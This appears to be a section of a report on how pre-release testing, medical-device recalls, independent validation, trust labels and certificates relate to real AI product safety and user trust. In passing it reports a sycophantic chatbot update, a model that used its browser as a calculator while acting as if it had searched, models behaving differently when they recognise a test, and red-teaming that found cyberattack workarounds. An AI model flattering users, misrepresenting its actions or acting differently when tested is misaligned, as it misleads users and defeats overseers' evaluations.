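OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before launch. OpenAI had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates in future.

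OpenAI fixed one gap in its testing, but others remained. In May, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. It still had no test for that problem when it launched a new default model in August.

### Recalls of authorised medical AI

Recall records for medical devices give a rough count of how often a pass turns out to be wrong, though a recall may mean repairing a product rather than removing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that, by November 2024, companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States, or 6.3 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that the FDA clears by comparison with an existing product. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no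 reported clinical validation.

Newer work makes that last finding less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), half within 458 days of authorisation. They recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But after the researchers accounted for other differences between the devices, the link between clinical studies and fewer recalls was much weaker, and the data were compatible with no link. Hardware seems to matter more, since companies recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1 percent of software-only products.

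A poor clinical study may also do little to predict whether a device is safe in use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which examined the same 903 devices, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 that were recalled, but details of the study's design for only four of those 13.

The 95 percent of authorised AI devices that have not been recalled may not all work well, because a recall happens only if someone notices a fault. A tool that misses twice as many tumours as its maker promised could go unnoticed and stay on sale for years. Many recalls are also unrelated to accuracy. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75 percent of the recalls it counted to software issues, such as lost scans and wrong doses of medication. A test of whether software can recognise a disease would not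 find these problems.

Recalls are also common among devices that go through stricter approval. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices of all kinds approved over a decade had serious recalls. Researchers found no consistent way to predict which devices would be recalled from the evidence available before approval. These devices are riskier than most medical AI, so more recalls are expected.

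### When hospitals check the developer's figures

Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, sells hospitals a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic tested the first version at three sites and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would result in an AUROC of 0.5.

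Independent researchers got worse results. A 2021 test at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the alarm setting tested, the tool caught only a third of the patients with sepsis, and 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

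Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the tool to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But when the alarm was set to catch 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

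Even for the revised version, the score depends on what researchers count. The tool recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when it judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.62 when it judged each prediction separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses might learn to ignore an alarm that is wrong this often, even if a hospital manager is satisfied with the 0.86.

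Products that have passed the same official checks can also perform very differently. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three tools for detecting bleeding in the brain on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had the EU's CE marking and FDA clearance. One found 90 percent of the bleeds, while the others found 64 and 61 percent.

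The typical gap between tests and use may be smaller than these examples suggest. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) pooled many studies and estimates that commercial tools lose about 8 percent of their sensitivity in real use. Some lose little or none. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) reports that a tool for spotting blood clots in the lungs did well on 5,042 patients at a British hospital trust and found 11 cases that doctors had not recorded.

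### Why products behave differently in use

Test cases often differ from what users do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much this matters for chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tried to predict whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers instead took real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies.

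When the rate of a kind of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying real conversations did so 92 percent of the time. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare but serious failures. Outside testers are at a disadvantage in replaying conversations because they don't have the company's recent ones. Tests using an older public collection correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 64 percent of the time.

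Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and failures are independent, a user who gets 200 replies has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Failures in real conversations may not be independent, because a chatbot builds on what it has already written. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several further replies did not meaningfully improve their predictions, but the real conversations they started from could already include many messages.

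A pass also applies only to the version that testers examined. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a finding that 44.9 percent of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology have had software updates. Results can also get worse after release for other reasons, such as changes in the patients or in how doctors record information. A prediction model used across the US veterans' health system gave more false alarms over time.

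A company that builds a product on a tested model adds its own instructions, data and tools, any of which can change how the model behaves. Even OpenAI had trouble imitating its own product for testing. One of its models, GPT-5.4, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think the main cause was that their test environment did not match ChatGPT closely enough. A test of the model alone is even weaker evidence of how it will behave in a tutoring app that another company builds on it.

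Developers can also tune a product to the test, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a chatbot, all of which fail in 2 percent of conversations, and tests each version on 200 conversations. The chance that at least one version fails in at most one conversation is about 85 percent. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, its failure rate will appear to be 0.5 percent or less, although it is still 2 percent.

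Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The effect of an AI's mistake depends on how people respond to it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an experiment with 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explaining the advice did not significantly help. But people can catch errors. In Kenyan clinics that used a language model, reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients nevertheless found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm that researchers attributed to the tool.

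### Faults that tests catch before release

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the public hears about the faults that tests miss, but seldom about those that developers fix before release. In the example at the start, even the test that catches only half of the unsafe products stops 100 of them from reaching users unrepaired. Passing that test is weak evidence that any one product is safe, but the test still prevents a lot of harm.

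In documented cases, the British and American government institutes that test frontier models have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI also searched for weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, found new ways to get the model's help with cyberattacks, and blocked them.

Tests by customers can work in the same way. The Stockholm hospital compared the three tools for detecting brain bleeds before adopting any of them, and it now plans to introduce only the best one. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis tool came too late for its early users, but they helped identify faults that Epic addressed in the second version. For example, the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

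A fix made after a failed test also needs testing. If a developer trains a chatbot on the exact conversations it failed and then repeats the same test, a pass may mean only that the chatbot has learned those conversations.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a product after release can reveal some of the problems that tests missed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals track a tool's accuracy, how often staff override it, and how long patients wait. They also want hospitals to decide in advance which results would make them restrict the tool or return to an earlier version. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result once people are used to the tool.

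Reports of problems can be a useful warning. In the study by Ren and colleagues, companies recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both an American database of incident reports and a collection of European safety notices, but only 2.7 percent of those that appeared in neither. The link is partly circular, because a manufacturer may issue a safety notice as part of a recall. And 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, so these reports would have given no warning of about half the recalls.

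Faults are not always repaired quickly once they are found. In the study of 950 devices, 59 percent of the recalls were still unresolved when data collection ended, and 20 recalls had been open for more than three years. A chatbot company can act faster because it controls the software that everyone uses. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, but only after the rollout was complete. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy as well as what users liked.

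Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their predicted rates of misbehaviour before release, then measure the real rates in the same way afterwards. Over several releases, outsiders could learn how far to trust a developer's tests. The developer would still measure both rates itself, so an auditor would need to check that it had not changed the method or left out bad results.

Monitoring is least useful for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million, but it would happen about 50 times a week in a chatbot with 500 million weekly conversations. If the failure is a rude reply, the company can wait for complaints and fix it, but if the chatbot gives working instructions for a biological weapon, the harm may be done before anyone complains.

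## How labels and certificates change users' trust

If tests predict behaviour imperfectly, people need to know how far to trust a product that has passed one. Most people can't read the test records, but they may see a mark or a label. In most of several experiments on AI products, a label made people trust a product more, at least when someone explained what the label meant.

### What users see of a check

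A job applicant may never see the CE marking on a hiring tool, because it comes with the product the employer buys. New York City's bias audit summaries are meant to be public, but students who searched for them seldom found one. Anyone can read a frontier model's system card, but developers write it largely for specialists.

Voluntary labels are easier to see but not always easier to interpret. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre, awards a seal meant to stand for "verified quality and transparency" and the responsible use of AI. Users can't tell from the seal alone how often the product is wrong.

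The Digital Trust Label, from a Swiss non-profit foundation, has more specific criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company gets the label. Outside auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee then reviews the audit, and the company must fix any failures. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

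The researchers showed this label to 12 people. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". "Reliability" could also mislead people, because the researchers' example of it is keeping the service running, and a hiring tool that is always running could still reject the best candidates.

These studies can't show how many people notice a label in ordinary life, because the researchers showed participants the label. There are some hints that people miss a lot. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had volunteered to talk about AI labels, and several didn't notice that a label's icons were colour-coded until they saw a second label. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, published by the British government, found that most participants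 didn't want more information once they knew a product was certified. They relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand. For products that seemed very risky, such as self-driving cars, many wanted to see other people use them first.

### How much a label raises trust

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated both from 0 to 100. After reading about the Digital Trust Label, they rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had the label.

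| | Before | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

About 81 percent of participants said they would prefer an AI product with a label, and 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept its decision. But everyone answered the same questions before and after reading about the label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected. A second group that answered twice without seeing a label would have shown how large this effect was. The foundation that owns the label also paid for part of the sample, although the researchers say they alone designed and analysed the study.

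de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first problem by assigning people at random to see a label or not. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", an invented AI system, to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation. They then rated their intention to use such systems on a seven-point scale. The third experiment added a low-stakes system that recommended music.

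| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 people, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | 1.10 |
| Second | 232 people, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.21 |
| Second | As above | Detailed | 2.46 |
| Third | 846 people, chosen to represent the UK by age, gender and ethnicity | Detailed | 0.55 for music, about 0.72 for hiring |

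The simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the label and the scenario were the same, which is a good reason to be wary of both figures. Most participants in both experiments lived in Germany, and their average age was about 28.

In the third experiment, which had the largest and most representative sample, the detailed label's effect on hiring was less than a third of its effect in the second. The researchers told the comparison group that the system had no certificate, which should, if anything, have made the effect larger. The smaller figures are therefore probably the better guide. Across both uses, the average intention to use the product rose from 3.40 to 4.04 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so the label moved people from slightly unwilling to neutral.

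*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood this kind least.

### Whether the stakes matter

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between hiring and music, even though participants agreed that a hiring decision would matter more to them.

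The Swiss and UK results are closer than they appear. In the Swiss survey, the label raised willingness to use AI by 3.8 points more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, equivalent to about 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. The difference in the UK experiment was 0.17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.56, so it is compatible with both a difference as large as the Swiss one and no difference.

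Part of the Swiss difference may arise because people already rated their willingness to use low-stakes AI at 72 out of 100, which left less room for it to rise. Among the 66 people who chose hiring, willingness started at 36 and rose to 64.

A 2020 European Commission white paper proposed voluntary labels for low-risk AI and compulsory requirements for high-risk AI. Scharowski and colleagues argue that labels could also show that high-risk AI has met the compulsory requirements. In their survey, 63 percent wanted a label more for the high-stakes use they had chosen, while 22 percent wanted it more for the low-stakes one. But if people respond about as strongly to a label on a music app as to one on a hiring tool, a label awarded carelessly could do much more harm on the hiring tool.

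### Products without a label

A label on one product can also affect how people judge products without one. In the UK experiment, each participant rated two systems, such as one that assessed job applications and one that assessed university applications. Some saw a label on one of the two, while others saw no labels. People who had seen a labelled system rated their intention to use the unlabelled one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among those who had seen no labels. They also rated its competence 0.30 points lower. The label had no clear effect on whether they thought the unlabelled system cared about them or had integrity.

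People who saw both labelled and unlabelled systems were therefore about one point more willing to use the labelled one, and nearly 30 percent of that gap came from thinking worse of the unlabelled one. This gives companies a strong reason to want a label. It is also unfair to makers of good products who can't afford an assessment or are waiting for one.

The loss of trust might be smaller in a shop. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that some AI systems had a certificate and that this one did not, but shoppers usually get no such warning about a product without a label.

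*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested what happens without that warning. The 100 participants were German speakers living in Germany or Austria. Each rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants with made-up brands. Some had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low, while others had no label.

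Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green, and participants were willing to pay more for a product with a better grade. Advertising slogans made no difference, and the labels didn't affect what people thought of the brands. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI responded more strongly to both good and bad grades.

Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. An earlier study by Pfeuffer of data security and privacy labels found the same pattern. When people know nothing about a product, they seem to assume it is average.

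This is a problem for voluntary schemes. The maker of a fridge that would get a red label can leave the label off, and customers will treat the fridge as though it were yellow. The maker of a yellow fridge gains nothing by paying for an assessment. Only the makers of green fridges have a reason to take part, so shoppers would see green labels but no warnings. Shoppers could, in theory, become suspicious of unlabelled products by reasoning that a company with a good grade would display it. Pfeuffer's participants had no particular reason to think this way, because nobody had told them that makers could hide a bad grade.

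Pfeuffer argues for compulsory labels with several grades, which would expose the worst products. With a pass-only label, a product that failed looks the same as one that nobody has assessed. But compulsory grades need a defensible line between green and yellow, and Pfeuffer thinks objective criteria for drawing it don't yet exist. An easier option would be to require that uncertified products be labelled as uncertified, as in the UK experiment, but this would penalise good products awaiting assessment.

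### Whose certificate people accept

People say they want an independent body to award labels. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should do it, 49 percent of the answers named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 percent a company.

The preference looks weaker when people judge one certifier at a time. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, divided 404 people in the UK into four groups. Each group rated one kind of certifier for eight uses of AI, including medical scans, social housing, policing and insurance prices, on a scale from 1 (very much disapprove) to 7 (very much approve).

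| Who certifies the AI | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government did significantly better than either of the last two, but not significantly better than the non-governmental organisation. Its advantage appeared in health and public safety, but not in finance or social benefits. The researchers chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so the government's lead might be larger elsewhere.

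The last two rows matter most for existing rules. Participants approved of a company certifying its own AI about as much as they approved of certification by a commercial auditor. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not understand the difference, or may imagine that a company which certifies itself has strict internal controls. Another possibility is that people understand the difference but don't trust an auditor who works for profit. In either case, a company that pays for an outside audit may gain little extra public approval, and users may give a self-declared CE marking as much weight as a commercial auditor's certificate.

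Many of the professionals whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of a central, independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that the authority would be subjective, for example because someone might bribe it. One preferred to test models personally.

### Simple and detailed labels

A short label is quick to read but leaves out most of what an assessor found. Fischer and colleagues showed interviewees labels with real measurements of two image-recognition models. Each label gave the model's accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness to distorted pictures, along with a grade that combined these measures.

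The smaller model got an A although it was right only 63 percent of the time. The larger one was right 81 percent of the time but got a C, partly because it used about 2.7 times as much energy per picture. Someone who wanted to save electricity might agree with those grades, but someone who wanted to identify poisonous mushrooms would not, and would choose the worse product if they relied on the grade alone.

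The interviewees liked being able to compare models quickly, but some misread the details. One took "robustness" to mean that the model seldom made things up, a common problem with chatbots that these models don't have. Several wanted to weight the measurements themselves or see a fuller explanation on a second page.

De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted the detailed label more than the simple one. The detailed label listed the seven principles that an EU expert group had proposed for trustworthy AI. These principles are the same for every product, so participants couldn't learn from the list how well MyJob met any of them.

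Pfeuffer's traffic lights worked similarly. Participants read a short description of the same seven principles, but were not told how the grades combined them or what a product had to do to get a green light. They still trusted the green products more.

### More trust or better-placed trust

Trust is well placed when people rely on good products and avoid or double-check bad ones. To find out whether a label helps with this, researchers would have to vary both the label and the quality of the product. De Almeida, Pfeuffer and their colleagues couldn't do this because they had invented the products. The Swiss survey also used hypothetical products, and nobody had assessed any of these products. Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random and set out to study only how trustworthy the products seemed.

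Suppose one hiring tool is fair, another is biased, and applicants can't tell them apart. The UK results suggest that people would be about one point more willing to use whichever tool had the label, and the experiment would have produced the same figures whether that tool was fair or biased.

The same results give a rough idea of how good the test behind a label needs to be. On average, a label raised people's intention to use a product by 0.64 points, while a label on another product lowered it by 0.29 points. Let *m* be the share of unsafe products that get the label by mistake. The average change in people's intention to use an unsafe product is then

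0.64*m* − 0.29(1 − *m*)

This is zero when *m* is about 0.31, so the test would have to catch more than about 69 percent of unsafe products for labels to make people warier of them on average. With a test that caught only half, like the middling one in the earlier Bayes example, people's intention to use unsafe products would rise by about 0.18 points. Their intention to use safe products would rise more, by about 0.59 points if 95 percent of those passed, so people would still become better at choosing between products.

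These figures come from imaginary products, so the real threshold could be quite different. The calculation also treats all unsafe products as equally harmful. But it shows why a rise in trust is a poor measure of a label's success, because a label with no test behind it would also raise trust until people found out it was untested.

The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the Digital Trust Label didn't include an AI product's accuracy, and some feared that it could encourage "blind trust". The researchers recommend adding measures of performance. Fischer and colleagues used labels that did include real measurements, but they asked for opinions and didn't test whether people then relied on the right model.

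Researchers could test this directly by giving people several real AI tools, some much more accurate than others, and showing a label to half the participants. They would count how often each group followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The earlier experiment with biased advice for clinicians varied the quality of the advice but tested explanations, not labels.

The closest result is a second-hand summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of research on certified systems that prove unreliable. Users' trust reportedly fell more sharply when an unreliable system had a certificate than when it had none, because the certificate had raised their expectations. If this is right, people correct misplaced trust, but only after they notice the failures.

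### Trust as a reason to check less

In one common definition, trusting a product means checking it less often. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a mathematical model of users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users choose whether to adopt the product and how often to check it. Over time, both groups copy what has worked well for others.

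Suppose a developer earns 10 in each round that someone uses its product, making the product safe costs 3 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1 per round. If users never check whether a product is safe, a safe product earns 10 − 3 = 7 per round and an unsafe one earns 10 − 1 = 9, so developers make unsafe products. A user who checks stops using an unsafe product after the first round, so the developer averages only 0.9 per round from that user over ten rounds.

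If *s* is the share of users who check, an unsafe product earns 9(1 − *s*) + 0.9*s* per round. This falls below 7 when *s* is above about 0.25. A quarter of users can therefore protect the rest by checking, as long as developers can't tell which users check.

Checking takes effort, and once most products are safe, people who check do no better than people who don't. They gradually stop checking, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that products stay safe and widely used when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making it safe, and when checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally.

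This is a model, not an experiment, and real users often can't recognise an unsafe product even when they check. But it suggests that a label linking to clear test results could lead more people to check by making it easier, while a label that says only "trustworthy" could persuade people that they no longer need to. In the example, if everyone stopped checking, the penalty would have to rise from 1 to more than 3 before safe products were more profitable.

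## Whether users and buyers choose differently

In most of those label experiments, participants rated imaginary products, and it is easier to say you would use a product than to pay for it. No published study appears to have measured whether a certificate or label on a real AI product changed how many people bought or used it. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where insurance records show which authorised products doctors use, and from studies of labels on websites, phone apps and household devices.

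### Authorised medical AI that few patients receive

When an American doctor uses certain kinds of AI, the bill to the insurer includes a code for that service, so researchers can count how often doctors use it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted these bills for adults with commercial insurance from 2018 to 2023 in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*. They found them for 8,272 of about 16 million eligible patients, or roughly one in 1,900. Yearly use grew about twentyfold, from 335 services to 6,939, but three-quarters of all the services used one kind of software, which estimates from a CT scan how well blood flows through the heart's arteries.

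AI-enabled care is also rare in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the consultancy Manatt, counts 104,769 patients who received such care in 2023, up from 2,582 in 2018. The 2023 figure was about 0.16 percent of the programme's roughly 66 million beneficiaries. Manatt thinks a trial by the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Minnesota, may have inflated it. Nearly 13,000 of every million beneficiaries in Minnesota received AI-enabled care that year, compared with 136 per million in Vermont.

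Some products have a billing code but almost no users. In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified 16 AI procedures with billing codes. By June 2023, only four had more than 1,000 claims, and two had none. The low counts are partly because many of the codes were only about a year old.

Claims also miss a lot of AI. Serif Health, which sells data on medical prices, tracked 48 AI billing codes in March 2026, while the FDA's list has more than 1,600 devices. A hospital that pays for software from its own budget, or buys a scanner with AI inside it, files no separate claim for the AI. Doctors may therefore use more authorised AI than the low counts suggest, but the counts do show that a product can be authorised, have its own billing code and still reach very few people.

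### Payment, convenience and evidence

A new AI service usually starts with a temporary billing code. The American Medical Association, which issues the codes, explains in *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* that temporary codes let records of use build up until a service meets the higher standard of evidence for a permanent code. But a temporary code doesn't guarantee payment, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. Hospitals may therefore wait for insurers to pay before they use a product, while insurers wait for evidence from its use.

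Insurers often refuse to pay. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that Medicare paid for only 17,014 of the 53,586 AI services that radiologists billed in 2023. The researchers behind the figures couldn't tell why Medicare refused the rest. Radiologists had billed for just 1,507 such services in 2018, so billing grew despite frequent refusals. But 91 percent of the services that Medicare paid for over the whole period were the same heart-scan analysis that dominates commercial insurance.

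Clinics may make little use of an AI product even when it has good evidence and a payment code. A prospective study supported the diabetic eye-screening software IDx-DR, and this kind of screening got its own payment code in 2021. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Medicare's national rate for the screening was about $45 in 2021, compared with $930 for the heart-scan analysis, according to Wu and colleagues. A clinic with few diabetic patients might not recover the cost of the equipment and staff time.

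Convenience seems to matter a great deal. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as size and finances, they found that hospitals with Epic's patient-record software were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with other systems. This is probably because a tool inside the record system already has access to the patient's data and appears on a screen doctors already have open. Inconvenience may be slowing the use of AI in intensive care. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found 36 AI devices for intensive care on the EU and US markets, but describes routine use as slow and attributes this to problems with putting the tools into practice.

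The most widely used AI in the hospital survey was software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes, which 73 percent of hospitals used. The share of hospitals with any kind of generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, but note-taking software generally doesn't need authorisation. When the law doesn't require an official check, hospitals evidently adopt products that save doctors time without waiting for one.

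Evidence that a product helps patients seems to matter less to buyers. Radiology has far more authorised AI devices than any other field, but Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three of the 1,059 to a registered trial. Many hospitals also kept using Epic's original sepsis tool for years after an independent test found it unreliable.

Hospitals increasingly run their own checks. Among those that used machine learning, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that tested for bias rose from 45 to 57 percent. It is unclear how often a bad result led a hospital to drop a tool.

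### What organisations look for when they buy

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study of how buyers choose between products that have all passed the official checks. It covers a £21 million programme to buy AI for 66 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). Suppliers first had to show that they met rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Regional networks of trusts then each compared four to nine bids. Across the ten networks in the study, 16 suppliers bid and two were successful.

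Bidders had to pass the official checks, so those checks couldn't help the networks choose a winner. Most winning tools had the highest quality scores. Every network also had to consider equity, but interviewees said this generally didn't change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking".

Some members of the selection panels doubted their ability to tell the bids apart, and some had too many technical documents to read. A demonstration on the hospital's own computers might have helped them more than another certificate. The programme expected hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023, but by June 2025 only 43 of the 66 trusts had done so.

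Companies that sell AI to other businesses often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, the certificate covers a company's system for handling matters such as risk and human oversight, not the accuracy of any one product.

Most of the figures on whether buyers demand this certificate come from companies that profit from it. ISMS.online, which sells help with certification, claims that roughly 70 percent of major buyers in technology, finance and healthcare require it for contracts that involve a lot of AI, citing a 2024 source. A-LIGN, which sells audits, predicts in *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* that the certificate will become a basic requirement within two years, but concedes that the market hasn't fully caught up. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a certificate that 70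 percent of major buyers required in 2024 would already be a basic requirement.

Independent evidence is scarce. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors. In it, 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Investors aren't customers, but a purchasing manager who also can't judge the evidence may settle for a certificate or a familiar vendor.

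Detailed documentation can put a seller at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that describes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, a risk it could avoid by revealing little. The seller would benefit from frankness only if buyers rewarded it, and an inexperienced buyer may prefer the product with no listed faults.

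### US federal purchasing rules

A large customer can require sellers to provide information. Since December 2025, American federal agencies have had to follow OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, when they buy large language models. New contracts must require the models to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must also ask each vendor for four things:

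- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules

An agency may ask a vendor for more information, such as the results of bias tests. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to end the contract.

OMB does not require an independent audit, and its rules expire in December 2027 unless it extends them. Hickok (2026), whose organisation campaigns for independent evaluation, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that nobody has specified how detailed a card must be. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, and most major developers already had a contract. Hickok also says the government kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok after civil society groups complained that it was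 neither objective nor neutral. If so, the principles had little influence on that decision.

The required documents could still affect purchases, because OMB lets agencies use them to compare bids if they say so when they invite bids. Otherwise the documents will work much like the NHS's entry requirements, which every serious bidder could meet. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with especially strong rules for health and defence.

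The General Services Administration, which arranges many federal contracts, issued its own AI clause in October 2026, before formal rulemaking began. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that officials could use the clause immediately, but Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives 19 October as its effective date. It is too early to know whether the clause has changed what agencies buy.

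### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

A seal can lead people to worse products if untrustworthy sellers are more likely to have it. Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for problems such as unwanted software and junk email. He found that 5.4 percent of sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites.

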